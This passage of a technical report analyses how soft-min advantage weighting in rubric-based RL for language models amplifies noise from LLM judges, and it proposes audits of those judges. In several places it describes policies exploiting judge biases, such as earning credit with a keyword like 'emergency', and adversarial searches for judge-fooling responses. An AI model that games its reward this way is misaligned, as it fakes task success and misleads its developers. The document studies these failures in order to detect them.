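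A channel's average share can be low even when the channel makes rare but serious errors. In the same ten-channel example at $k = 2$, the coin-toss channel has an average share of 2.3. If all sixteen responses instead meet the tenth criterion and the judge wrongly fails one of them, the channel's average share is only 1.2. But the failed response loses 2.72 in advantage, and the error adds about twenty times as much variance to the group's advantages as the coin tosses do.

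The experiment provides little evidence about this second case because no condition isolated occasional false fails on nearly mastered criteria. It corrupted a weak channel at high rates, which mostly produces failures with moderate Z-scores.

### Why a null result was likely

Corrupting a reward channel changed HealthBench scores by between −0.007 and +0.008 across the methods. Montero and colleagues interpret this as no detectable degradation at this sample size, not as proof of no effect. Their caution is justified because the test was unlikely to detect harm.

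The corrupted channel was one of 5 to 17 reward channels. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that if each of $M$ equally weighted criteria has independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, the noise in their mean has variance $\tau^2/M$. If only one criterion is noisy, that variance falls to $\tau^2/M^2$. So with ten independent channels of equal variance, a pure-noise channel contributes 10% of the variance in GDPO's advantage.

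HealthBench also barely distinguished the methods at this model size. Without added errors, the best checkpoints averaged 0.178 for GDPO and 0.180 for both soft-min and hard-min. Since replacing the whole objective changed the score by only 0.002, corrupting one channel is unlikely to change it visibly. Final scores differed more between methods, but they also varied more between seeds. Soft-min's final scores had a standard deviation of 0.020, so the difference between two five-run averages has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03, compared with about 0.007 for the best checkpoints. Montero and colleagues do not state which checkpoint their corruption comparison uses.

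The policy may not have been learning much from this channel anyway, in which case it would lose little when the channel became random. The researchers recorded the channel's marks before and after corruption, and the change from early to late training differed by at most about 0.015 between the two. If the recorded signals are average marks, this difference limits how much the true pass rate could have changed. At 50% flips, the average corrupted mark stays near 0.5 whatever the policy does, so the true pass rate changed by no more than about 1.5 points. At 25% flips, corrupted marks change half as much as true ones, so the limit is about 3 points. But the paper does not report how much the policy improved on this channel without corruption, so the noise itself may have prevented improvement.

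The original marks came from gpt-4o-mini, so the reward was probably noisy even in the uncorrupted runs, and the experiment measures the effect of adding more noise. The rough error rates estimated in the previous section imply a gap of only 0.61 between the average marks for met and unmet medical criteria before any corruption. Flipping 25% of the marks halves that gap to about 0.30.

These results cover only one model size, 300 training steps, and errors that did not depend on the response. Montero and colleagues point out that the policy could not learn to exploit such errors. A small gap between the corrupted and original signals is therefore not evidence that soft-min resists exploitation.

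### Experiments that corrupted the whole reward

Other researchers have corrupted much more of the reward, though none of them used soft-min. The closest parallel comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, who trained models to write short Python programs. Each problem had three unit tests, which work like three rubric criteria, and the reward was the share of tests passed. They flipped 10% of test results in four different patterns and evaluated the trained models with the correct tests. The table shows the best validation scores:

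| Pattern of errors | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the group flip together | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test flips for every response in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests flip for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result flips separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

A given response has the same expected reward in all four patterns. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so at a rate of 10% the average update still points in the correct direction. Flipping single results or single responses instead changes which responses score higher than others. Independent flips, the kind used in the RVPO experiment, lowered Qwen's score by 4.6 points when they affected all three tests. Most of these corrupted settings had only one or two runs, and the validation set had 90 problems, so the ranking of the patterns is tentative.

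GRPO's tolerance of reversed groups may not carry over to soft-min. Because soft-min penalises a lone failure far more than it rewards a lone pass, reversing a response's Z-scores does not simply reverse its advantage, so opposite errors do not cancel.

Flipping a single yes-or-no reward often does modest damage. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters trained on school mathematics reached 51.7% accuracy after 60 steps with correct rewards and 51.6% with 10% of rewards flipped. With 30% flipped, the two seeds reached 48.1% and 50.1%. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap for GRPO, which averaged 37.4 on four mathematics benchmarks with correct rewards and 32.2 with 25% flipped. However, it compares the noisy run after 200 steps with the clean run after full training, so shorter training may explain part of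 the gap.

The choice of model can matter more than the error rate. In a study surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. The RVPO experiments used only Qwen2.5 models. The direction of the errors also matters. In another study in the survey, false fails and false passes reduced the gap in average reward by the same amount, but the policy scored 16.0 when the errors were mostly false fails, 14.6 when they were mostly false passes, and 20.8 without errors. The RVPO experiment included a harsh judge but did not test a lenient one.

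The best evidence on uneven weighting comes from *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford student project by Budianu and Bejar. They studied an objective that gives extra weight to rare successes. If $K$ of $N$ responses succeed, each success has an advantage of $(N-K)/K$ and each failure has −1. A lone success among sixteen responses therefore gets +15, even if it is a false pass. Soft-min instead gives extra weight to rare failures.

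For a model with half a billion parameters trained on arithmetic puzzles, flipping 10% of the marks reduced accuracy on a single attempt from 51.3% to 29.8%. The chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts fell only from 78.0% to 74.0%. In a replay of recorded responses with 10% flips, false passes received 30.8% of the objective's gradient weight. In a simplified simulation with 20% flips, accuracy fell from 0.665 to 0.253 with the objective, but only from 0.891 to 0.696 with a conventional one.

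The real training results come from single runs of 50 steps, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable. Still, the project supports the concern that an objective that concentrates on rare outcomes is sensitive to errors about those outcomes. For soft-min, the corresponding errors would be false fails on easy criteria.

### A more informative experiment

A stronger test would begin with tasks where a program can check every criterion, such as coding problems with ten or more unit tests. The researchers would then know the correct mark for each criterion and could add errors to an otherwise accurate reward. A medical version could follow, with a reference panel to check the judge.

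Further experiments should corrupt anywhere from one channel to all of them. Some of these should be channels that nearly every response passes, with false-fail rates of perhaps 2% to 5%. The existing experiment used high error rates on a weak channel, which is a useful comparison but a less dangerous case.

A good test would make some errors depend on a feature of the response. Egashira and colleagues offer a way to choose features by their "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage, computed from correct marks, of the responses that contain the feature. Rewarding a common feature with a negative conditional advantage made training collapse, while rewarding a common one with a positive value usually led to a plateau. The test should include both types of feature, plus random errors at the same initial rate.

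Matching the initial error rate is necessary but not enough to predict the outcome. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one. Accepting only wrong answers on one side of the correct one produced fewer errors at the start but a worse policy, especially for one of the two models. Real judges can also do more harm than random flips. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the judge's reward kept rising while the true score fell. They ran this only once, and the judge's overall error rate may explain part of the loss.

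The risk coefficient should go well above 2. Montero and colleagues suggest estimating its scale from early training as

$$k^* = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\min_j Z_j|\,\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_Z^2\right]}$$

This estimate is the value of $k$ at which the approximate variance penalty is as large as the typical lowest Z-score. It was about 4.4 in the rubric runs, more than twice the highest value in the corruption test, so anyone who used it directly would be training outside the tested range. At $k = 4.4$, the coin toss in the ten-channel example changes the advantage by 0.52, compared with 0.29 at $k = 2$.

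Training should last at least 500 steps, since policies in earlier studies took up to 478 steps to exploit a judge's bias. A 300-step run with the 3-billion-parameter model took about two hours on eight H100 chips, so the researchers could train for longer and use more than five seeds.

The main outcome should be the uncorrupted pass rate on each criterion, because an overall benchmark can hide a loss on one of them. It would also help to compute every advantage with and without the added errors and measure how far the two values differ, as Yazdani and colleagues did for fixed sets of responses. This would show the harm to the training signal more directly than weight share. The design should also include tests outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where noisy mathematics rewards cut a small Llama model's score on a science benchmark from 73.9 to 43.9.

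The right baseline for each objective's corrupted runs is its own uncorrupted runs, since the objectives already differ without added errors. If corruption lowers soft-min's performance more than GDPO's, and the difference grows with $k$, then soft-min's amplification of noise is harmful in practice. If both drop by about the same amount, improving the judge matters more than changing the objective.

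## The same failure in worst-group training, and the remedy found there

Researchers training classifiers met a similar problem several years before soft-min reached rubric training. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, became influential around 2020 as a way to stop a classifier from neglecting part of its data. It sorts the training examples into known groups, such as patients from different hospitals, and trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss (the error measure that training reduces). Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which lets a large group outweigh a small one.

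"Group" has a different meaning in GRPO, where it refers to several responses to one prompt. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines GRPO with group DRO and distinguishes these groups from group DRO's, which are bins of prompts, for example prompts of similar difficulty. "Data group" is a convenient name for such a bin.

### Training on the noisiest labels

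In a small experiment in *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) showed that label noise can make group DRO train only on the group with the noisy labels. They generated points with two random features and labelled each point by whether the features added up to more than zero. Two groups had 450 examples each and a third had 100. They then flipped 20% of the labels in one of the larger groups and trained a linear classifier with group DRO.

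A linear classifier with two features cannot memorise randomly flipped labels. Even with the correct rule, its average loss on the noisy group cannot fall much below 0.50, the cross-entropy of a label that is wrong 20% of the time. The same rule can bring the loss on the clean groups close to zero. The noisy group therefore kept the highest loss, and the 550 clean examples had no influence on training.

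On test data without flipped labels, group DRO's worst-group loss averaged 0.35 over six runs. Common Gradient Descent, the method Piratla and colleagues propose, reached 0.25, and its learned parameters varied about a sixth as much between runs. The damage was moderate, probably because all three groups followed the same rule, which the classifier could still learn from the noisy labels, though less precisely.

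Common Gradient Descent trains on the data group whose update most reduces the average loss over all groups. This helps when the groups have something in common, but when their gradients are unrelated, the update is the same as group DRO's. The method would therefore offer little protection on a rubric whose criteria are largely unrelated.

Methods that select individual examples can do worse, because they may pick the mislabelled ones. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a classifier, then trains again with extra weight on the examples that had high loss. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the label. With clean labels, JTT reached 86.6% accuracy on the worst data group, compared with 71.0% for ordinary training. With random label noise added, it fell behind the paper's own method. On synthetic data,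 JTT gave most of the extra weight to mislabelled points, and the classifier memorised them.

The proposed remedy, bitrate-constrained DRO, adds weight only to examples that a simple feature separates from the rest, such as birds on an unusual background. Randomly mislabelled photographs share no such feature, so the method cannot easily single them out. With clean labels, it was within half a point of JTT on Waterbirds. The paper acknowledges that the protection fails if a simple feature separates the mislabelled examples. A judge that always misses advice in the last line makes errors of this kind.

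Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that earlier attempts to fix this often confused two kinds of uncertainty. The data a model is used on may differ from its training data, which is a reason to prepare for bad cases. But the training data may also be corrupt, in which case some apparent bad cases are false. They treat the two separately, which soft-min does not do, and prove that, for a class of linear models, the error in the estimated objective grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction.

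### Minimising regret instead of loss

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, offer a more general remedy. Their argument, put in terms of data groups, has four steps:

1. Let $R_g(f)$ be the loss of model $f$ on data group $g$, and let $R_g^*$ be the lowest loss that any available model can reach on it. No amount of training can remove $R_g^*$.
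2. Data groups differ in $R_g^*$, for example because some have noisier labels.
3. Group DRO minimises $\max_g R_g(f)$. A noisy group can have the highest loss even when the model is already close to the best possible on it, so training gives up large gains elsewhere for small ones there.
4. The difference $R_g(f) - R_g^*$, called regret or excess loss, measures how much the model could still improve. Minimising the largest regret directs training to the group with the most room for improvement.

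They illustrate it with two distributions and two models. The first distribution always produces 0.1, and the second is a coin toss between 0 and 1. Each model is a single guess at the mean, 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, and the loss is squared error. The guess 0.3, for example, has an average loss of $(0.3^2 + 0.7^2)/2 = 0.29$ on the coin toss.

| Guess | Loss on 0.1 | Loss on the coin toss | Worst loss | Regret on 0.1 | Regret on the coin toss | Worst regret |
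|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6 over 0.3 because 0.6 lowers the worst loss, which is on the coin toss, by 0.03. But 0.6 also raises the loss on the first distribution by 0.21. Minimising the worst regret selects 0.3 instead.

For squared error, Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, separate the two parts of the loss exactly:

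$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(h(X)-Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_D\big[(h(X)-h_0(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

Here $h(X)$ is the prediction and $h_0(X)$ is the true average of the label $Y$ for that input. The last term is label noise, which depends on the distribution $D$ but not on the model. It equals 0.25 for the coin toss. Without the noise term, the guess 0.3 has an error of 0.04 on both distributions, while 0.6 has an error of 0.01 on the coin toss and 0.25 on the other distribution.

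The subtraction matters only when the weights depend on the losses. If the weights are fixed, subtracting a constant from each group's loss shifts the weighted average but doesn't change which model minimizes it.

Minimizing the worst regret can also lead to a poor choice of model. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models, whose losses on two distributions are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and, with their small constant set to 0.01, (0.51, 0.4). The worst regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so the regret objective chooses the second model despite its loss of 0.9. DRO chooses the third, which they call "arguably the right choice". The regret objective goes wrong here because it compares every model's loss on the first distribution with 0, a loss achieved only by a model that fails completely on the second.

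That standard is also unknown in practice. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm solves a complete training problem at every iteration. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead run a separate optimiser for each data group alongside the main one, and use that optimiser's current model to estimate the lowest loss achievable on the group. They prove that their method converges almost as fast as possible for convex problems. Hastings and colleagues reach an equivalent objective for squared error without fitting a separate model to each group, which saves computing time when there are many groups.

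Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, apply the idea to patients who have had different medical tests. If a patient's tests predict the outcome poorly, the loss stays high with any model. The researchers estimate each group's attainable loss on patients held out from training, then lower the estimate by a safety margin, because an estimate that is too high would hide a real weakness. Compared with other methods, their system reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% and excess loss by up to 95%. It also shares information between groups in a new way, so regret does not explain all of the gain.

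Minimising the worst loss isn't always a mistake. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies linear regression in which an adversary shifts the whole data distribution slightly. With only a few outputs to predict, DRO's regret grows no faster than the best achievable rate. With many inputs and outputs, its regret can be larger by a factor that grows with the square root of their number, while minimising regret still achieves the best rate.

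### From data groups to rubric channels

The connection between group DRO and soft-min is closer than an analogy. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, study a version of group DRO with an optional penalty on uneven weights. If that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, the soft-min advantage $A$ is the same calculation applied to the channels of one response:

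$$A = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lambda_j Z_j + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lambda_j\ln(M\lambda_j)\right\}$$

The minimum is over all non-negative weights $\lambda_j$ that add up to 1, and soft-min's own weights $w_j$ attain it. Soft-min therefore scores a response under the least favourable weighting of its criteria, subject to a penalty, scaled by $1/k$, for moving away from equal weights. When $k$ is large, this penalty is small even if all the weight is on one criterion.

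Cao and colleagues allow arbitrary label noise, but they guarantee only that the trained model's worst-group loss is within a constant factor of the best attainable. This guarantee is weak if noise makes even the best attainable worst-group loss high.

For a rubric, the counterpart of $R_g^*$ is the part of a channel's shortfall that the judge causes. If errors depend only on the deserved mark, a policy that always meets a criterion still gets an average mark of just $1-\rho^-$, where $\rho^-$ is the false-fail rate. Regret is then the gap between this attainable mark and the policy's actual average. Consider two criteria from the chest-pain rubric, with invented error rates and a false-pass rate of 10% on both:

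| Criterion | Responses that meet it | False-fail rate | Average mark | Attainable mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: when to call an ambulance | 95% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 4: three warning signs | 80% | 5% | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

Criterion 3 has the lowest average mark even though the policy has nearly mastered it. The policy fails four times as often on criterion 4, which has the largest gap.

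The gap can also mislead, because a poor judge shrinks it. It equals $(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)(1-q)$, where $\rho^+$ is the false-pass rate and $q$ is the share of responses that meet the criterion. Suppose only half of the responses met criterion 3 and its judge had a false-fail rate of 50% and a false-pass rate of 30%. The gap would be 0.10, still smaller than the 0.17 on criterion 4, although the policy would now be much weaker on criterion 3. Dividing the gap by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ recovers the true failure rate, but this requires knowing both error rates.

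### Where the analogy fails

Label noise in a fixed dataset is repeated, so Piratla and colleagues' classifier was trained on the same flipped labels in each of 400 passes. A judge marks new responses each time, and RVPO's medical runs visited each prompt fewer than one and a half times on average. The policy therefore has little opportunity to memorise a random false fail the way the JTT classifier memorised its mislabelled points. But unlike a classifier, the policy can change the responses that the judge marks.

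Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) describe this difficulty for reward models in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They allow for reward errors of a limited total size for each prompt and minimise the policy's worst regret against the best policy under the same altered reward. In practice, this adds a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely produces.

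At their best checkpoints, policies trained this way scored 1.43 on a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human preference. GRPO reached 1.27, the older method PPO 1.20, and standard DRO only 0.79. This supports using regret rather than worst-case value in language-model training. However, the experiment used a single reward with errors spread across responses, so it did not test whether regret helps choose between criteria.

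"The best attainable score" is also ambiguous because the policy can influence its own marks. If the judge accepts any response containing the word "emergency" as meeting criterion 3, a policy can get an average mark of 1.0 on that channel without mentioning an ambulance. The gap in the table would then be 0.33 instead of 0.03, and training would concentrate on closing it by exploiting the judge's error. As in Agarwal and Zhang's example with three models, the standard would come from something undesirable. Measuring the attainable mark on responses that really meet the criterion avoids this.

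Another difficulty is that $R_g^*$ also reflects the model's limits. A small policy may be unable to work out when chest pain is an emergency, however accurate the judge is. A regret objective based on the policy's own best performance would stop pushing the policy to improve on that criterion. That may use training efficiently, but the omission would still be unacceptable to a patient.

Estimating the standard with a separate optimiser for each criterion is infeasible, because RVPO's medical prompts have between 100,000 and 340,000 criteria in total. Estimates from a few responses are too rough. If researchers estimated the attainable marks in the table from sixteen correct responses per criterion and used a margin like Konti and colleagues', here the half-width of an ordinary 95% interval, the gaps would become about 0.25 for criterion 3 and 0.22 for criterion 4. This would put the two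 criteria back in the wrong order. Pooling similar criteria would give better estimates, provided that the judge errs on them at similar rates.

Z-scores create a further mismatch, because normalisation cancels any attainable mark subtracted beforehand. But normalisation also protects soft-min from the most extreme form of group DRO's failure. A channel's Z-scores average zero within each group of responses, so no channel can be the lowest for every response just because its judge is harsh. In Piratla and colleagues' experiment, group DRO gave the noisy group all the weight, three times an equal share, whereas in Montero and colleagues' corruption test, soft-min gave a channel of coin tosses only 1.19 times an equal share.

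Finally, regret corrects the average mark but not errors in individual marks. Group DRO averages the loss over many examples before it selects the worst data group, so the remaining noise is mostly a steady level that a baseline can remove. RVPO weights the channels separately for each response, using one mark per channel. Suppose all responses meet criterion 3 and the judge wrongly fails one in twenty. The policy's average mark is then 0.95, the highest attainable, so its regret is zero. Yet soft-min still penalises a response with a single false fail as heavily as it would without the regret correction.

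In this respect, soft-min is more like JTT, which also reacts to individual cases. The remedy in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* is to add weight only to failures that share a simple feature. This would address a lone false fail more directly than a baseline would, but it would also reduce the penalty for a response that really was the only one to leave out the ambulance advice.

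## Telling a weak policy from a noisy judge

A failing mark on criterion 3 gives the same Z-score whether the response left out the ambulance advice or the judge missed it. Telling the two cases apart takes extra evidence. Some of this evidence comes from figures that training already computes, and some takes more work, up to a second training run.

### Weight shares and pass rates

The simplest check is to log each channel's recorded pass rate and weight share. A high weight share on a criterion that nearly every response passes suggests a noisy judge, because the failures that soft-min weights most heavily are also the most likely to be judge errors.

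An average share can hide the problem. In the earlier example of one false fail among sixteen responses, the channel's average share was only 1.2. It is more useful to count how often a single channel takes more than half of a response's weight, and to record that channel's pass rate.

Each prompt has its own rubric, so tracking groups of criteria with similar requirements makes more sense than tracking fixed positions in the rubric. Even these groups may be too coarse. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu built the answers from known parts, so the correct mark for every item was certain. In the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge made 85 errors on 34 of the 130 checklist items. Five items accounted for 25 of the errors.

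A high weight share is harder to interpret when the criterion's pass rate is middling. If the pass rate on a hard criterion rises from 12% to 50% and its weight share rises too, the policy may be learning, or the judge's marks may have become random. The logs also look the same whether the policy has mastered a criterion or the judge passes every response on it.

The warning about nearly mastered criteria is an inference from the soft-min formula. Montero and colleagues published weight shares for one rubric position but did not compare them with pass rates.

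### Judging the same rollouts twice

The next check is to have the same judge mark the same rollouts again with the same prompt. The correlation between the two sets of marks is the channel's reliability. If the errors are random, the correlation also indicates how closely the marks follow the true scores.

Let $T$ be the mark a response deserves, which is 1 for a share $q$ of responses and 0 for the rest. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two verdicts on the same response, each of which independently differs from $T$ with probability $p$.

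1. The two flips are unrelated, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ vary together only because both depend on $T$.
2. The average verdict is $1-p$ when $T=1$ and $p$ when $T=0$. The gap is $1-2p$, so the covariance of the two verdicts is $(1-2p)^2\,q(1-q)$.
3. Each verdict has variance $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the recorded pass rate. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation:

$$R = \frac{(1-2p)^2\,q(1-q)}{m(1-m)} = r^2$$

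Here $r$ is the correlation between deserved and recorded marks. The result also holds when false fails and false passes have different rates, with $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ in place of $1-2p$.

With $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.25$, $R$ is 0.25, so real differences between responses account for a quarter of the variation in the marks. Averaging $n$ verdicts keeps that part and divides the variance of the errors by $n$. The reliability of the average is then

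$$R_n = \frac{nR}{1+(n-1)R}$$

which educational testing knows as the Spearman–Brown formula. Four verdicts raise the reliability from 0.25 to about 0.57, and twenty would raise it to 0.87.

The percentage of verdicts that agree is a poor substitute for the correlation. Suppose 97% of responses meet a criterion, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of those and passes 10% of the rest. Two readings by the judge would agree on 90% of marks, but the reliability would be only 0.30. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses this kind of percentage: the share of responses that receive exactly the same score from 0 to 100 on three readings. Exact agreement is hard to reach on a scale that long, but easy with yes-or-no marks when almost everything passes.

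Pooling different prompts can also inflate the result. Suppose every response meets a criterion on half of the prompts, no response meets it on the other half, and the judge flips 5% of marks. The correlation across all the marks is 0.81, but the responses within each group all deserve the same mark, so any differences that soft-min receives are noise and the reliability is zero. The calculation should therefore subtract each group's average before pooling. Pooling is still necessary because sixteen pairs of marks give a standard error of about 0.24 when the reliability is 0.25.

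For the same reason, low reliability does not prove that the judge is bad. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates reliability across reworded judge prompts, treats values above 0.7 as acceptable, and takes low values as a sign that the model cannot serve as a judge. Zhu objects that any such ratio depends on how much the responses differ. One such ratio, KR-20, measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank responses. In Zhu's experiment it was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for error-free marks, so it did not reveal the judge's errors. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, varying only the spread of the responses moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

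A similar threshold for repeat judging would reject even a good judge. If a judge wrongly fails 1.6% of the responses that meet a criterion and wrongly passes 1.4% of those that don't, the rates of inconsistency that Yazdani and colleagues found for GPT-5.5, its reliability is 0.64 on a criterion that 97% of responses meet. This figure is a poor measure of the judge, but it does describe the scores that soft-min receives for that criterion, and soft-min will amplify their noise however well the judge does elsewhere.

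A version of the test that needs fewer judge calls repeats only the failing verdicts. If 970 of 1,000 responses meet the criterion, and the judge has the same error rates (5% wrong fails and 10% wrong passes), it fails about 75 responses. On a second reading, it fails about 27 of those again, or 35%. Of those 27, 91% don't meet the criterion, compared with 36% of the original 75. On a criterion that half of the responses meet, the judge would repeat 86% of its failing verdicts.

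### When the judge repeats its mistakes

Judging the same responses repeatedly cannot detect errors that the judge makes every time. Suppose half of the responses meet a criterion, and the judge consistently misreads 20% of all responses and flips 8.3% of its marks at random. Its total error rate is 25%, as in the earlier example, and the squared correlation with the truth is still 0.25, but the reliability is now 0.69. Averaging four verdicts raises the reliability to 0.90 but the squared correlation only to 0.32. Reliability is an upper limit on the squared correlation with the truth, so a low value shows that the marks follow the truth poorly, but the judge may still be inaccurate when the value is high.

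Experiments with repeated verdicts fit this account. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote of three to five verdicts from the same judge gave most of the possible gain in agreement with human labels, and that further votes could not correct consistent errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) took 50 verdicts per question and found diminishing returns only after about 20, but it measured the reliability of the combined verdict rather than its agreement with human labels. Reliability can keep rising after accuracy stops improving, which may explain the difference.

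*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI judges that score essays, compares their errors with the disagreement between two trained human raters. The best judge beat this benchmark on only one of four essay sets, and the audit concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." It also found that sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. At temperature zero, one judge gave identical scores on every repeat.

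A training judge at temperature zero could therefore pass this test perfectly while making many errors. If it misses the ambulance advice in a response, it will miss that advice every time it scores the same text, but it may find it after a trivial change elsewhere in the response. Such errors can act like random noise across rollouts, even though scoring the same response repeatedly shows no noise.

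A reward model with a continuous score can estimate its own uncertainty. Pan and colleagues train one to predict a range of plausible rewards for each response, where a wide range means the score is unreliable. They calibrate the ranges on held-out data similar to the training data, so the calibration guarantee weakens once the policy writes responses unlike that data. A judge that returns only "met" or "unmet" doesn't provide such a range.

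### Rewording the criterion and editing the response

A judge may repeat an error when it marks a response again with the same wording, but not when the criterion is reworded. A judge could mark the same responses once for "tells him to call an ambulance if the pain comes on at rest" and once for "advises ringing emergency services if he has pain while resting". If the verdicts differ more often than they do between repeats with the same wording, the judge is reacting to the wording, or the two versions do not mean the same thing. The same-wording repeats are needed as a baseline because two readings by a judge that flips 5% of its marks at random disagree 9.5% of the time. Zhu recommends rewording the judge's general instructions in the same way and warns that three versions are too few for a precise estimate.

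*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), an auditing method from Amazon, separately measures stability under repeats, stability under rewording and agreement between judges. Of the six rubric sources it compared, none was best on every measure. Rubrics from AgentEval had the most stable scores under rewording and the highest agreement between judges, while those from Auto-Rubric had the fewest reversals when the same judge compared the same responses again. A good result on one of these tests therefore does not guarantee good results on the others.

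Rewording a criterion doesn't reveal errors that the judge makes under every wording, but editing the response can reveal some of them. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) at the data company Surge AI describe in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* how rubric authors test each criterion before training. The author grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the words "his heart". Once the rubric authors specified that alliteration meant repeated stressed initial consonants, the judge gave the right verdict both when the poem met the criterion and when it didn't.

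For criterion 3 of the chest-pain rubric, useful edits would include these:

| Edit | Correct verdict afterwards | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the ambulance advice | Unmet | The judge gives credit for something else, such as a general warning about heart attacks |
| Add the advice to a response that lacks it | Met | The judge overlooks it or demands more than the criterion does |
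| Move the advice to the last line | Met | The verdict depends on position |
| Replace the advice with the word "emergency" | Unmet | The judge rewards a keyword |

Each edit needs several responses and repeated verdicts, since a single verdict can change by chance.

Zhu's constructed answers are a large test of this kind. Each answer contained some of the ten required statements and, in place of many of the others, a similar sentence on the same topic. The judge gave credit for 10.4% of the missing statements and rejected only 0.1% of those present. In one answer about refrigerators, the judge gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. These rates probably understate the errors in real training, because the required statements that were present appeared word for word.

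Edits reveal only the weaknesses that somebody thinks to test. Roy and colleagues automate the search with a model that writes responses intended to score highly while violating the purpose of a criterion. A separate model checks whether each high-scoring response is an exploit, without seeing the score or the strategy. The Verified Fool Rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Rewriting the criteria reduced it from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, went from 0.531 to 0.519). Agreement between judges is therefore a poor guide to how easily a policy could fool them. The Verified Fool Rate does not measure false fails, and it may count exploits that the policy would never produce.

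A judge can also respond correctly to every edit and still enforce a bad criterion. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with their Spanish but fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish. A criterion that takes the request literally would reward lists of beginner vocabulary, and the judge could apply it without error. Mehta and colleagues therefore restate what the user wants before they write any criteria. The criterion is also at fault if nobody can agree on an edit that would change the correct verdict. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria in their source data as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including demands for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to check against.

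### Checking the heaviest failures with a reference panel

A panel of stronger judges provides an outside standard. Mahmoud and colleagues used one to measure exploitation, but their exploitation rate counts only newly credited criteria, so false fails cannot enter it. An audit for soft-min should start with the failing verdicts that carry the most weight. A counterpart to the exploitation rate would be

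$$F = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(1-c_{ij})\,v_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(1-c_{ij})}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the training judge's mark for response $i$ on criterion $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the soft-min weight, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if every panel member marks the criterion as met. $F$ is the share of soft-min's weight on failing verdicts that goes to probable errors. This measure is a suggestion based on how soft-min works, and nobody has tested it in training.

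One step of RVPO's medical training produces about 7,700 to 26,000 marks, but a panel could estimate $F$ to within about 7 percentage points by auditing only 200 failing verdicts, drawn in proportion to their weight. Panel members should not see the training judge's verdicts, and the sample should include some passing verdicts because false passes can hide a weakness completely.

The share of failures that the panel overturns measures how misleading the failures are for soft-min. The judge's false-fail rate measures how strict the judge is, and it can be much lower. On the criterion that 97% of responses meet, the judge wrongly fails only 5% of the responses that meet it, but a perfect panel would overturn 64% of the failures.

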